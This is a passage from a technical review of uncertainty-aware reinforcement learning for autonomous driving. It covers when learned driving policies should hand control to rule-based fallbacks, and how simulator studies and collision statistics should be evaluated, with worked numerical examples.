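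The other cars follow their sampled paths whatever the ego vehicle does, and the planner takes the predictor's probabilities at face value.

The planner in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) relies less on its learned model. It tries action sequences in the model and measures the spread of the best feasible ones. When the spread is wide, the planner shifts its next round of proposals towards a rule-based driver, which works directly from observations and so avoids errors in the model's representation of the traffic. The paper treats the spread as epistemic uncertainty, but the spread is also wide when two options are equally good, a problem shared by the entropy that Zhang and colleagues used.

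## When should a learned driving policy give way to a fallback?

That overtaking planner relies on a rule-based driver when its learned model looks unreliable, but it keeps using the learned model. Other methods hand over control entirely to a *fallback policy*, a trusted and usually rule-based policy. In the simplest case, the fallback is a single action such as hard braking. Some methods hand over when the learned policy is too uncertain. Stricter ones let the learned policy act only when it is better than the fallback with high confidence.

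### A limit on disagreement

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, set a limit on uncertainty for a 16-metre lorry on a simulated three-lane motorway. Ten networks with randomised priors estimate the Q-value of each action, and the *coefficient of variation* divides the standard deviation of their estimates by the mean:

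$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sigma(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The lorry takes the action with the highest mean among those whose $c_v$ is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it stays in its lane and brakes at 4 m/s². In the earlier five-network example, $c_v$ is 0.37 for merging and 0.09 for waiting. A threshold of 0.2 rules out only merging, while a threshold of 0.05 rules out both actions and triggers the fallback.

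An LCB trades value against uncertainty, whereas under this rule uncertainty has no effect below the threshold and value has no effect above it. Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02 because the $c_v$ of the chosen actions had settled at around 0.01 in ordinary test drives after about four million training steps.

They then put the lorry in situations outside its training. In one, a car had stopped in its lane 300 metres ahead, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The lorry was travelling at 25 m/s and could detect vehicles up to 200 metres away. A standard DQN policy braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble would have crashed too, because it gave its highest Q-value to keeping the same speed. But $c_v$ exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped car came into range, and the fallback braked in time, since stopping from 25 m/s at 4 m/s² takes only 78 metres.

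In another test, the lorry was behind a slow vehicle it had reason to overtake, while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s. In training, no car's desired speed had exceeded 35 m/s. The DQN policy changed lanes and caused a collision. With the ensemble, $c_v$ was above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for braking gently, so the lorry braked gently, let the car pass and then overtook. The threshold ruled out only the dangerous lane change, so the fallback was not needed. But the margins were small, since a threshold of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change and one of 0.01 would have ruled out gentle braking too. Each test demonstrates a single situation, so the results do not include a collision rate.

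Dividing by the mean also makes the measure depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Estimates with a standard deviation of 1 have a $c_v$ of 0.0125 if their mean is 80 and 0.1 if it is 10, although the uncertainty about the return is the same. If the mean is negative, $c_v$ is also negative and falls below any positive threshold, unless the program takes the absolute value.

### Collisions at an intersection

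Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, measured how many collisions such a threshold prevents. Their ego vehicle crosses an intersection with one to four other cars, which follow IDM. A quarter of these cars stop at the intersection and the rest drive on, whatever the ego vehicle does. The ego vehicle chooses four times a second whether to go, give way or follow one of the other cars. The fallback gives way with up to 10 m/s² of braking, about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

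In this task, the $c_v$ of the chosen actions averaged about 0.04, and 99% of the values were below 0.15. Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2, ten times the motorway threshold, so a suitable threshold for one task is a poor guide to another. Setting it much lower would cause more false alarms. A threshold at the 99th percentile would reject the policy's preferred action in 1% of ordinary decisions, or about once every 25 seconds at four decisions a second.

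In 100 test episodes that resembled its training, the trained ensemble had occasional collisions without the threshold and none with it. In one collision, the policy braked too late, and its uncertainty rose sharply while it was making the wrong decisions. Ensembles can therefore detect some rare situations within normal traffic, because the networks get little training on them.

Hoel and colleagues also tested the policy with faster surrounding cars. These cars had desired speeds of 8 to 12 m/s in training, but in each test they all had the same speed, set between 10 and 20 m/s. The threshold prevented most but not all of the collisions, and the ego vehicle used the fallback in more episodes as the speed rose. In one test at 20 m/s, the policy predicted that the ego vehicle would cross ahead of an approaching car. As the ego vehicle neared the point where it had to brake, the uncertainty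 of every action exceeded the threshold, and the fallback stopped the vehicle.

This is better evidence than the motorway tests, because the same trained policy drove with and without the threshold. However, faster cars are mildly novel, since only their speed is outside the usual range.

Disagreement between networks does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, so Hoel later combined an ensemble with learned distributions of returns. This method, *ensemble quantile networks*, estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. At simulated intersections with blocked views, the policy used the aleatoric estimate to balance risk against lost time, and high epistemic uncertainty triggered the fallback. Hoel still assumes that a separate safety layer monitors every decision, and leaves open whether a learning-based method can guarantee safety.

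### Acting only when confidently better

In *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) at Tsinghua University compare the learned policy with the rule-based fallback, because a policy can be certain and still drive worse than the rules, or uncertain and still drive better. They let the learned policy intervene only when the rule-based driver seems to have difficulty and confidence in the learned policy is high. They estimate this confidence with the Lindeberg–Lévy central limit theorem, which states that the average of $n$ independent results with standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

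Invented numbers can illustrate a simple version of such a test. The learned action has an average return of 8 over 25 trials, with a standard deviation of 5. The rule-based action has an average return of 7 over 400 trials, with a standard deviation of 4. The difference of 1 has a standard error of $\sqrt{25/25 + 16/400} \approx 1.02$, so the probability that the learned action is better is about 84%. If the designer requires 95%, the car keeps using the rule-based action. If the learned action's average and standard deviation are the same after 100 trials, the probability rises to about 97% and the car switches to the learned action.

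The normal approximation is least reliable for rare collisions. In the earlier merge, success is worth 10 and a collision, with probability 2%, is worth −100. A record of 25 merges has a 60% chance of containing no collision. The observed average would then be 10 with no spread, so the test would treat the merge as certain to be worth 10, although its true value is 7.8. A designer can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of trials, but for rare events that number is large.

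In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination did better than either the learned policy or the rules alone.

*Continuous Improvement of Self-Driving Cars Using Dynamic Confidence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Jiang et al., 2023) addresses the problem that more training data can make a learned policy worse. Its goal is "continuous improvement", in which further training raises performance or leaves it unchanged. The car starts with a default policy and learns from the data it collects while driving, so it needs no lengthy training beforehand. The method relies on a "worst confidence value", presumably the lowest performance that is still plausible given the data. In the example, subtracting 1.64 standard errors gives the learned action a lower bound of 6.4 after 25 trials, which is below the rule-based average of 7, and 7.2 after 100 trials, which is above it.

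Cao, Jiang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. They report that it matched or outperformed the default policy at every stage of training. Few methods of this kind have run on a real car. A demonstration can show that the switching works with real sensors and steering, but it provides little evidence about rare crashes.

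### Ten networks vote on a left turn

*Uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning* (Zhou et al., 2023) uses neural networks to make the same comparison. Its fallback is a rule-based planner that generates seven smooth paths and predicts the other vehicles' motion with a simple model, for example one that assumes they keep going straight at a steady speed. The planner rejects any path predicted to lead to a collision and follows the best remaining one, or brakes if none remain. The learned policy chooses among the same seven paths and braking.

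Ten networks, trained on different random samples of the experience, each compare every action with the one the fallback would take. The action that beats the fallback's in the most networks becomes the candidate. It replaces the fallback's action only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its average Q-value is at least as high as that of the fallback's action.
2. The share of networks that prefer it is above a threshold.
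3. Both actions have had enough training in similar states.

Suppose seven of the ten networks rate pulling out above waiting, which is the fallback's choice. With a threshold of 0.6, the car pulls out if it meets the other two conditions, but with a threshold of 0.8 it waits. Since each network compares its own estimates for the two actions, an error that raises both by the same amount does not change its vote.

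The training target is also unusual. Standard DQN assumes that the car will take the best-looking action at the next step. Zhou and colleagues assume instead that the fallback policy $\pi_b$ will act:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi_b(s')\big).$$

They chose this target to make training more stable, but it also gives a reason to expect improvement. If the networks are accurate, $Q^b(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once and following the fallback from then on. Let $V^b$ be the value of always following the fallback and $V^u$ the value of the combined policy, which takes action $a_u$. If $a_u$ is at least as good as the fallback's action in every state, then

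$$V^b(s) \le Q^b(s,a_u) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^b(s')\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma Q^b(s',a'_u)\right] \le \dots \le V^u(s).$$

With each successive inequality, the combined policy makes one more of the decisions that the fallback would have made. The combined policy's value is therefore at least as high as the fallback's from every starting state. The argument requires accurate value estimates, but the networks can agree on inaccurate ones.

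The standard target could make the car overestimate the value of an action when the fallback is about to regain control. Suppose pulling out has a 0.9 chance of success if the car then accelerates hard, but only 0.2 if the fallback takes over and brakes in the middle of the junction. Standard DQN learns a value near 0.9 and pulls out in either case. With Zhou and colleagues' target, the value is 0.2 when the fallback is about to take over, so the car waits.

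Because of this caution, the method undervalues any manoeuvre that needs several consecutive departures from the fallback. It makes ten decisions a second, so each Q-value describes a departure lasting only a tenth of a second, and the differences between actions' Q-values can be very small. A designer could recover some of the missed manoeuvres by treating the combined policy as the new fallback and training again, but Zhou and colleagues keep the original one.

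They tested the method on an unprotected left turn at a T-junction in CARLA, with 1,000 attempts per test. As training progressed, the success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% and stayed above the fallback's throughout. Plain deep Q-learning did worse than the fallback until about 120,000 training steps. With the fallback available, the car could use what it had learned long before the learned policy was good enough to drive alone.

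Requiring a minimum amount of training for each action improved the results further, so disagreement alone had not detected every unreliable decision. The variance of the ten estimates was 0.005 in a case the networks had trained on 431 times and 0.017 in one they had never trained on. The corresponding standard deviations, 0.07 and 0.13, differ by less than a factor of two, which may explain why disagreement missed some decisions. A count of past training separates the two cases much more clearly. To keep that count, however, Zhou and colleagues had to divide each quantity in the state into about ten intervals. With several vehicles, most of the resulting combinations will never occur in training, so the fallback will stay in control in all of those.

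The main weakness of the result is its reward design. Completing the turn earned 1, while a collision and getting stuck both earned 0, so the networks learned to predict whether the car would complete the turn and treated a crash as no worse than a delay. Even with perfect estimates, the guarantee would cover completed turns and not collisions. For example, if a fallback gets stuck in 30% of attempts and crashes in 3%, while a combined policy gets stuck in 1% and crashes in 4%, success rises from 67% to 95% but collisions rise by a third. The car also counted as stuck after standing still for five seconds, so waiting for a gap could count as a failure. Some of the improvement may therefore come from waiting less for gaps.

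### Caution that adjusts to the case

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, avoid an explicit handover. "Long-tail" cases are rare, dangerous situations with little or no training data. Several networks, trained on resampled data, predict how the surrounding vehicles will move. The planner considers nine paths and a full stop, estimates the return of each option under every network's predictions, and chooses the option with the best worst case:

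$$a^\star = \arg\max_a\ \min_{T \in \{T_1,\dots,T_n\}} Q(s,a,T).$$

Stopping is one of the car's options, and the car chooses the option with the highest worst-case value. It therefore stops when the predictions for the other options differ enough, and no one has to choose an uncertainty threshold. Suppose that stopping is worth 3. In a familiar situation, five networks value turning at 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8, so its worst case is 7 and the car turns. In an unfamiliar situation, they value turning at 9, 8, −200, 8 and 7, so its worst case is −200 and the car stops.

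The minimum is meant to be a lower bound on the true return with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds if the networks' predictions include the true behaviour of the traffic with that probability. Resampling makes this condition more plausible but cannot ensure it, because the networks can all make the same error.

Zhou and colleagues tested the planner in CARLA on an unprotected left turn, running it 50 times from each of 300 starting situations. The amount of training data ranged from plenty to none.

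| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected return, one network | 96.57% | 4.95 m/s |
| Adjusts its caution, two networks | 99.2% | 4.57 m/s |
| Adjusts its caution, five networks | 100% | 3.95 m/s |
| Adjusts its caution, twenty networks | 100% | 3.19 m/s |
| Avoids every place the other vehicles could reach | 100% | 1.02 m/s |

With five networks, the planner was as safe as the most cautious planner and almost four times as fast. Adding networks makes it more cautious because it uses the lowest estimate among them. All of these runs start from the same 300 situations, so they are weaker evidence than 15,000 independent runs would be. In the riskiest cases, where avoiding a collision was easier than completing the turn, the planner braked to a stop.

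Zhou and colleagues report speeds separately for rare and typical cases, which were 1.57 and 4.95 m/s for the planner with five networks. These figures need some caution because the split between rare and typical cases apparently differed between planners. Together with the overall averages, the speeds imply that rare cases made up about 30% of the tests for the five-network planner but 89% for the most cautious one.

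The study also excluded situations in which no action could prevent a collision and assumed that a sufficiently cautious planner can handle all the others. It therefore tests when to be cautious without testing whether caution works.

### Checking an update before it drives

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) compare whole policies instead of single actions. A newly trained policy replaces the current one only if a lower bound on its return is at least the current policy's estimated return. While the car drives, a rule-based policy also takes over whenever the learned one does not outperform it.

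The new policy has not driven yet, so Hu and colleagues estimate its return from drives by the current policy. They multiply the return of each recorded drive by a weight,

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which shows how much more likely the new policy is to take the same sequence of actions. A drive whose actions are twice as likely under the new policy counts double. Resampling these weighted returns many times then gives the lower bound.

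The weights become extreme over long drives. The weight is 131 if the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 recorded actions, and 0.006 if it is 5% less likely. A few drives can then determine the result. Resampling also provides no evidence about the consequences of actions the old policy never took, which may include the new policy's worst mistakes.

Hu and colleagues call the improvement monotonic, but the assurance is statistical and applies to one update at a time. If 20 new policies in a row are no better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

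Compared with PPO, their method raised the return by 44.7% when another car cut in suddenly, by 108.2% when one braked suddenly, and by 64.4% in everyday driving. Driving efficiency was 30.7% higher than with the rule-based planner. Percentage changes in return depend on the reward scale's zero point, so these figures do not show how many collisions the method prevented.

### A fallback learned from a person

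The fallback can be a person instead of hand-written rules. A variant of Filos and colleagues' planner queries an expert for help when its networks disagree. This saves the expert's time, but it misses cases where the networks agree on a mistake.

*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a human supervisor only in the first phase of training. The supervisor watches the car and takes over when it does something wrong. The program gives the human's action a value of +1 and the rejected action −1, then passes these values back to earlier states. It can therefore learn from stretches in which the human did not intervene, and needs no hand-written reward in this phase. A second policy then learns by trial and error to maximise an ordinary reward. This matters because human drivers may be too cautious, for instance staying behind a slow vehicle when they could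 safely overtake.

In the second phase, the program switches between the two policies based on its confidence, which it derives from predicted distributions of returns. Li and colleagues report better safety and efficiency than conventional reinforcement learning, imitation learning and earlier human-guided methods. They also tested the approach on real roads in complex traffic.

The supervisor's own errors limit how safe the guided phase can be. Li and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected cumulative probability of failure during that phase:

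$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon + \kappa + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the human takes an unsafe action, $\kappa$ is the probability that the human fails to stop an unsafe one, and $K'$ describes how much the human tolerates before stepping in. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K' = 1$ and both probabilities equal to 0.001, the bound is 0.21. Even a supervisor who rarely makes mistakes gives only a weak guarantee when decisions are frequent.

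A fallback learned from demonstrations can fail in the same unfamiliar situations as the policy it protects, a weakness that simple rules may not share. The spread of a return distribution may not reveal these situations, because it measures randomness in outcomes (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than unfamiliarity.

### Unsafe, late and frequent handovers

All of these methods depend on how good the fallback is when it takes over. Braking hard in lane worked for the lorry behind a stopped car. Suppose another driver is following the lorry one second behind, which is 25 metres at 25 m/s. If the lorry brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, the driver would need a gap of at least 37.5 metres to avoid a collision, so they collide. In such traffic, a false alarm from the ensemble can therefore cause a crash.

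A good fallback can also take over too late. At an intersection, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 5 metres to stop if it brakes at 10 m/s², but 10 metres at 5 m/s², a more realistic figure for a wet road. A handover 8 metres before the conflict point is therefore early enough on a dry road but too late on a wet one. The coefficient of variation can't detect this problem because it measures disagreement between the networks, not whether the fallback can still succeed. The training target of uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning addresses the problem more directly. An action that would leave the fallback unable to keep the car safe has a low Q-value, so the car should avoid it, but this protection depends on the accuracy of the value estimates.

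Frequent switching between the learned policy and the fallback is a problem even when each is safe on its own. Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from a crossing point, travelling at 8 m/s, and another car will reach that point in three seconds. With the learned policy, the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² and is 13 metres past the point by then. With the fallback, it brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after about 11 metres. If control alternates rapidly and each policy acts half of the time, the average is a deceleration of 0.5 m/s². After three seconds, the ego vehicle has travelled about 22 metres and is in the other car's path.

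Control switched quickly between the two policies in one left turn that Zhou and colleagues describe. The learned policy was in control at the start, the fallback was braking 0.2 seconds later, and the learned policy was back in control after 0.6 seconds. This handover avoided a likely collision. To limit jerky movement, each new path continues from the position, speed and acceleration of the last one, but the two policies can still produce opposite plans.

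A graded response is one way to reduce switching. Hoel and colleagues suggest replacing the hard threshold with a continuous confidence measure, which a more advanced safety function could use to slow the car gradually as confidence falls. Another option is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, or until uncertainty is well below the level that triggered it. This would keep the car on one plan, but every false alarm would last longer.

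## What do comparisons in simulation show?

Apart from a few hardware tests and road trials, the evidence for all these methods comes from simulators. A simulated collision rate depends on the method, but also on how the simulated drivers behave, what counts as a collision and how far the ego vehicle travels.

### The main platforms

| Platform | What it simulates | Do other drivers react? | What it leaves out |
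|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Simple motorways, roundabouts and intersections | Yes, by rules like IDM and MOBIL | Sensors, tyre slip, recorded behaviour |
| SUMO | Traffic on road networks | Yes, by rules for following and changing lanes | Sensors, detailed vehicle physics |
| CARLA | Three-dimensional towns with weather, sensors and vehicle physics | Yes, by rules | Real maps and recorded behaviour |
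| nuPlan | Recorded scenes from four cities | Vehicles replay their recording or follow IDM; pedestrians and cyclists always replay | Night, heavy rain, most perception errors |
| Waymax | Recorded nine-second scenes | Vehicles replay their recording, follow IDM or use a model the researcher supplies | Sensors, anything after nine seconds |

In highway-env, Leurent and colleagues compute each car's path from its speed and steering angle alone, so a wet road makes no difference. Hoel and colleagues trained their lorry policy in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility). They advanced the traffic in one-second steps and set the other drivers' willingness to cooperate in lane changes to zero, which made the task harder.

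*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source simulator in which researchers can choose the sensors and the weather. The simulator runs on a video-game engine, and *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that recent versions model wheel friction and suspension. CARLA can therefore test a whole driving system, from camera to steering, while the other four platforms mostly test decisions.

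nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan's 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Waymax, from Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, uses more than 100,000 short recordings from Waymo's cars. Each recording supplies one second of history and eight seconds to simulate, which is too short for most overtaking manoeuvres.

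### Replayed and reactive traffic

Replayed cars can't react, so they tend to cause collisions that a real driver would have prevented. IDM cars brake for anything ahead in their lane, which tends to prevent collisions even where a real driver would have caused one.

Fu and colleagues trained one DQN policy among IDM cars and another among replayed cars, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The IDM-trained policy collided in 6.5% of scenes with IDM cars and 25.2% of scenes with replayed cars. The replay-trained policy collided in 4.9% and 8.7%, respectively. Switching from IDM to replayed cars therefore almost quadrupled the collision rate of the IDM-trained policy but less than doubled that of the other. Fu and colleagues believe the IDM-trained policy had little incentive to learn to avoid collisions because the IDM cars stopped for it.

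IDM traffic can also lower the score of good driving. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded human drives in simulation, where they scored 75.9 out of 100 among IDM cars and 94.3 among cars controlled by a learned model. The IDM cars behave differently from the real ones, and the recorded drives cannot adjust to them. A simple rule-based planner scored 91.6 in the same IDM traffic, but this does not show that it drives better than the humans.

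### What the measures count

The *collision rate per episode* is the share of test drives that include a collision. Waymax counts any overlap between the outlines of two road users, while nuPlan's score penalises only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. Even the recorded human drives in Waymax register collisions in about 0.6% of scenes, because the recorded outlines contain errors. A policy with a rate of 0.6% may therefore have had no real collisions.

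The *collision rate per kilometre* is the number of collisions divided by the total distance driven. For example, if policy A crashes in 2 of 100 episodes and covers 500 metres in each, its rate is 0.04. If policy B crashes in 1 of 100 episodes and covers only 100 metres in each, its rate is 0.10, even though it has half as many collisions per episode.

The *success rate* is usually the share of drives that reach the goal without a collision and within a time limit, so crashes and timeouts count equally as failures. The *mean return* is the average reward over all drives. The *worst-case return* in an experiment is the lowest return observed. It tends to fall as the number of drives grows, so it is comparable only between tests with the same number of drives. It may also be well above the worst-case return in a robust MDP.

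*Time to collision* is the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two cars 20 metres apart and closing at 5 m/s have a time to collision of four seconds. If both travel at 30 m/s with 5 metres between them, the time to collision is infinite, although light braking by the front car could cause a crash. A low value is therefore a useful warning of danger, but a high value doesn't prove that the situation is safe.

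These safety measures don't penalise a policy that never leaves the stop line, because it causes no collisions, closes no gaps and gives its passengers a smooth ride. A collision rate therefore means little without average speed, distance covered or time spent stopped, which show how much the car moved.

nuPlan combines safety and progress in a single score for each scene:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_i m_i\Big) \cdot \frac{5T + 5D + 4V + 2C}{16}.$$

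Here $T$ is the score for time to collision, $D$ for distance covered relative to the human driver, $V$ for keeping to the speed limit and $C$ for comfort, all between 0 and 1. The multipliers $m_i$ are 1 in a faultless drive and can fall to zero for an at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving against the traffic or making too little progress. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum progress as 20% of the human driver's distance. A car that never moves therefore scores zero, but one that covers a quarter of the distance and is otherwise perfect scores $(5 + 1.25 + 4 + 2)/16 \approx 0.77$, or 77 out of 100, so very slow driving can earn a high mark even with this score.

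Many methods have a setting that controls caution, such as the $k$ in a lower confidence bound or the fraction of outcomes over which *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) computes the CVaR. Comparing methods at only one setting each can mislead. Running each method at several settings would show which has fewer collisions at the same average speed.

### A fair test

To measure the benefit of robustness, a study should compare the robust planner with a nominal planner that is identical except that it treats its best-guess model as correct. It also needs an oracle, like the one in the roundabout tests, to show how many collisions were avoidable. If the nominal planner crashes in 4% of drives, the robust planner in 2% and the oracle in 1%, robustness eliminates two thirds of the collisions that the oracle's knowledge of the traffic would have prevented.

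Comparisons also need a well-tuned rule-based planner, because beating a weak one proves little. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), plain IDM scored 76 to 77 on nuPlan and beat the best learned planner. The study's own rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 92 to 93. It generates variants of IDM with different speeds and sideways positions, simulates each and follows the best. *Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that these internal simulations assume the other cars don't react. PDM-Closed is thus a nominal planner with a crude model, and a robust method that beats only plain IDM may be worse than PDM-Closed.

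Methods compared in simulation should get the same amount of computation. Hoel and colleagues trained a ten-network ensemble and a single DQN for five million steps each. The ensemble took 72 hours and the DQN took 36, so the DQN could have trained for about twice as many steps in the time the ensemble took. Planners that search while driving should get equal time per decision.

Researchers also need to repeat training, because the same algorithm can produce good and bad policies by chance. One of Fu and colleagues' imitation policies, which chose its acceleration and steering from a continuous range, collided in 11.2% of scenes on average, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across three training runs. A study with a single run could easily have reported 6% or 16%. A version that chose from a fixed list of actions averaged 4.6% and hardly varied across runs.

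Finally, some of the simulated drivers should fall outside the uncertainty set. For example, if a planner assumes that drivers react within one second, the test should include some who take two seconds. The planner's guarantee does not cover these drivers, so only a test can show whether its performance drops slightly or severely.

The table lists which of these features the main studies had. A dash marks a feature that was absent from the main comparison or not evident in it.

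| Study | Ordinary version of the method | Oracle | Rule-based planner | Equal computation | Training runs | Unfamiliar traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leurent and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | – | – | None needed | – |
| Leurent and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Yes | – | – | None needed for the planner | – |
| Hoel and colleagues, motorway | Yes | – | Yes | No, 72 hours against 36 | 10 | Single cases |
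| Filos and colleagues | Yes | – | – | No, several networks against one | – | New road scenes |
| Zhou and colleagues, vote of ten networks | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| He and colleagues | Other algorithms only | – | – | Equal episodes | 5 | New densities and a new road, same driver model |
| Yu, Li and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | 3 | – |
| Pfaffmann and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Time per decision reported | – | – |
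| Marvi and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Equal training steps | 4 | Replayed drivers from other datasets |

The two studies with an oracle took their simulated drivers from the range the planner assumed. The studies with unfamiliar traffic had no oracle, so it is unclear how many of their collisions any planner could have avoided.

### How many episodes are enough?

If the true collision rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of $n$ episodes without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

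$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 episodes without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is about 3% per episode, as it was for the robust planner at the intersection. After 1,000, it is about 0.3%. If each of the 1,000 episodes covers 500 metres, the test covers 500 kilometres in all, and the data would still be consistent with a rate as high as one collision every 167 kilometres.

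Comparing two methods takes more episodes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between collision rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

episodes. Telling 10% from 5% takes about 430 episodes per method, telling 2% from 1% about 2,300, and telling 0.2% from 0.1% about 23,500. As planners improve, proving that one is better than another gets harder. With 100 episodes per method, a common number in this field, a study can reliably tell a rate of 1% only from one of about 10% or more.

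Testing both methods in the same starting situations, as Hoel and colleagues did with their 100 test episodes, makes it easier to tell whether one is better. Suppose method A crashes in 20 of 1,000 situations and method B in 10. If each method were tested in separate situations, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If the situations were shared, both methods might crash in the same 8, only A in another 12 and only B in another 2. The 8 shared crashes don't help show which method is better, but a split of 12 to 2 among the rest would arise by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

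More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. If each method's collision rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between two methods is uncertain by about 2.3 points either way with three runs of each.

### Five planners in *Shift & Drift*

Canevaro and colleagues, mostly at Mercedes-Benz, tested five existing planners in nuPlan's simulator to see how well they perform in unfamiliar places and when the car doesn't follow their commands exactly. PDM-Closed is rule-based. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner imitate human driving, and PLUTO does too but adds a layer of rules. CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort.

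The *semantic shift* track tests the planners in new cities. All five were trained or tuned on nuPlan's American and Singaporean roads, then drove in 1,182 scenes from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. These scenes have far more pedestrians and cyclists. Most datasets are recorded from cars, which miss road users hidden behind other vehicles, so a planner that leaves the recorded path can drive through a space where someone was standing. The new scenes were recorded by drones, which largely avoids this error.

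The *state-distribution drift* track adds random errors to the acceleration and steering commands. One type of noise is independent at every time step, like vibration. The other, an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, drifts slowly, like a crosswind:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\varepsilon_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the error at step $k$, $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh random number and $\theta = 2$ per second pulls the error back towards zero, so that it persists for about half a second. At the strongest of three levels, $\sigma$ is 1.5 for acceleration, in m/s², and 0.3 for the steering rate, in radians per second. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the drifting error is only about half as large at any moment as the independent one. But it does not average out as quickly. Left uncorrected for ten seconds, it changes the car's speed by typically 2.3 m/s, compared with 1.5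 m/s for the independent noise.

These are the scores in replayed traffic, with noise at the strongest level:

| Planner | nuPlan, no noise | nuPlan, independent noise | nuPlan, drifting noise | New cities, no noise | New cities, drifting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
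| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

CaRL ranked first in every test, and its lead grew from 1 point on familiar roads to 24.5 in the new cities. PLUTO fell from second place to third under noise and to fourth in the new cities. When IDM controlled the other vehicles in the new cities, PLUTO returned to second with 63.0, behind CaRL at 70.3, while the other three planners scored about 50. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that IDM cars leave PLUTO's rules more room than replayed cars do.

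Much of CaRL's lead comes from one town. Sindelfingen supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenes, and CaRL scored 73.5 there, compared with 27.2 for PDM-Closed. In Munich, the two were nearly equal. Across the four cities other than Sindelfingen, the reported scores average about 72 for CaRL and 63 for PDM-Closed.

The collision figures for the new cities support a different conclusion from the combined score. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's.

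| Planner | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | Progress, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | Progress, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 10.8% | 83% | 15.6% | 84% |
| PDM-Closed | 10.8% | 50% | 9.9% | 53% |
| PLUTO | 11.0% | 39% | 10.7% | 61% |
| PlanTF | 14.0% | 36% | 16.2% | 59% |
| Diffusion Planner | 21.1% | 49% | 28.0% | 74% |

In replayed traffic, CaRL and PDM-Closed collided equally often, so CaRL's higher score came mainly from driving further. In IDM traffic, CaRL had over 50% more collisions than PDM-Closed but also drove over 50% further, so their collision rates per kilometre were probably similar. Canevaro and colleagues credit CaRL with better safety and progress. The figures support the safety claim in replayed traffic if collisions are counted per kilometre, but they don't support it in IDM traffic.

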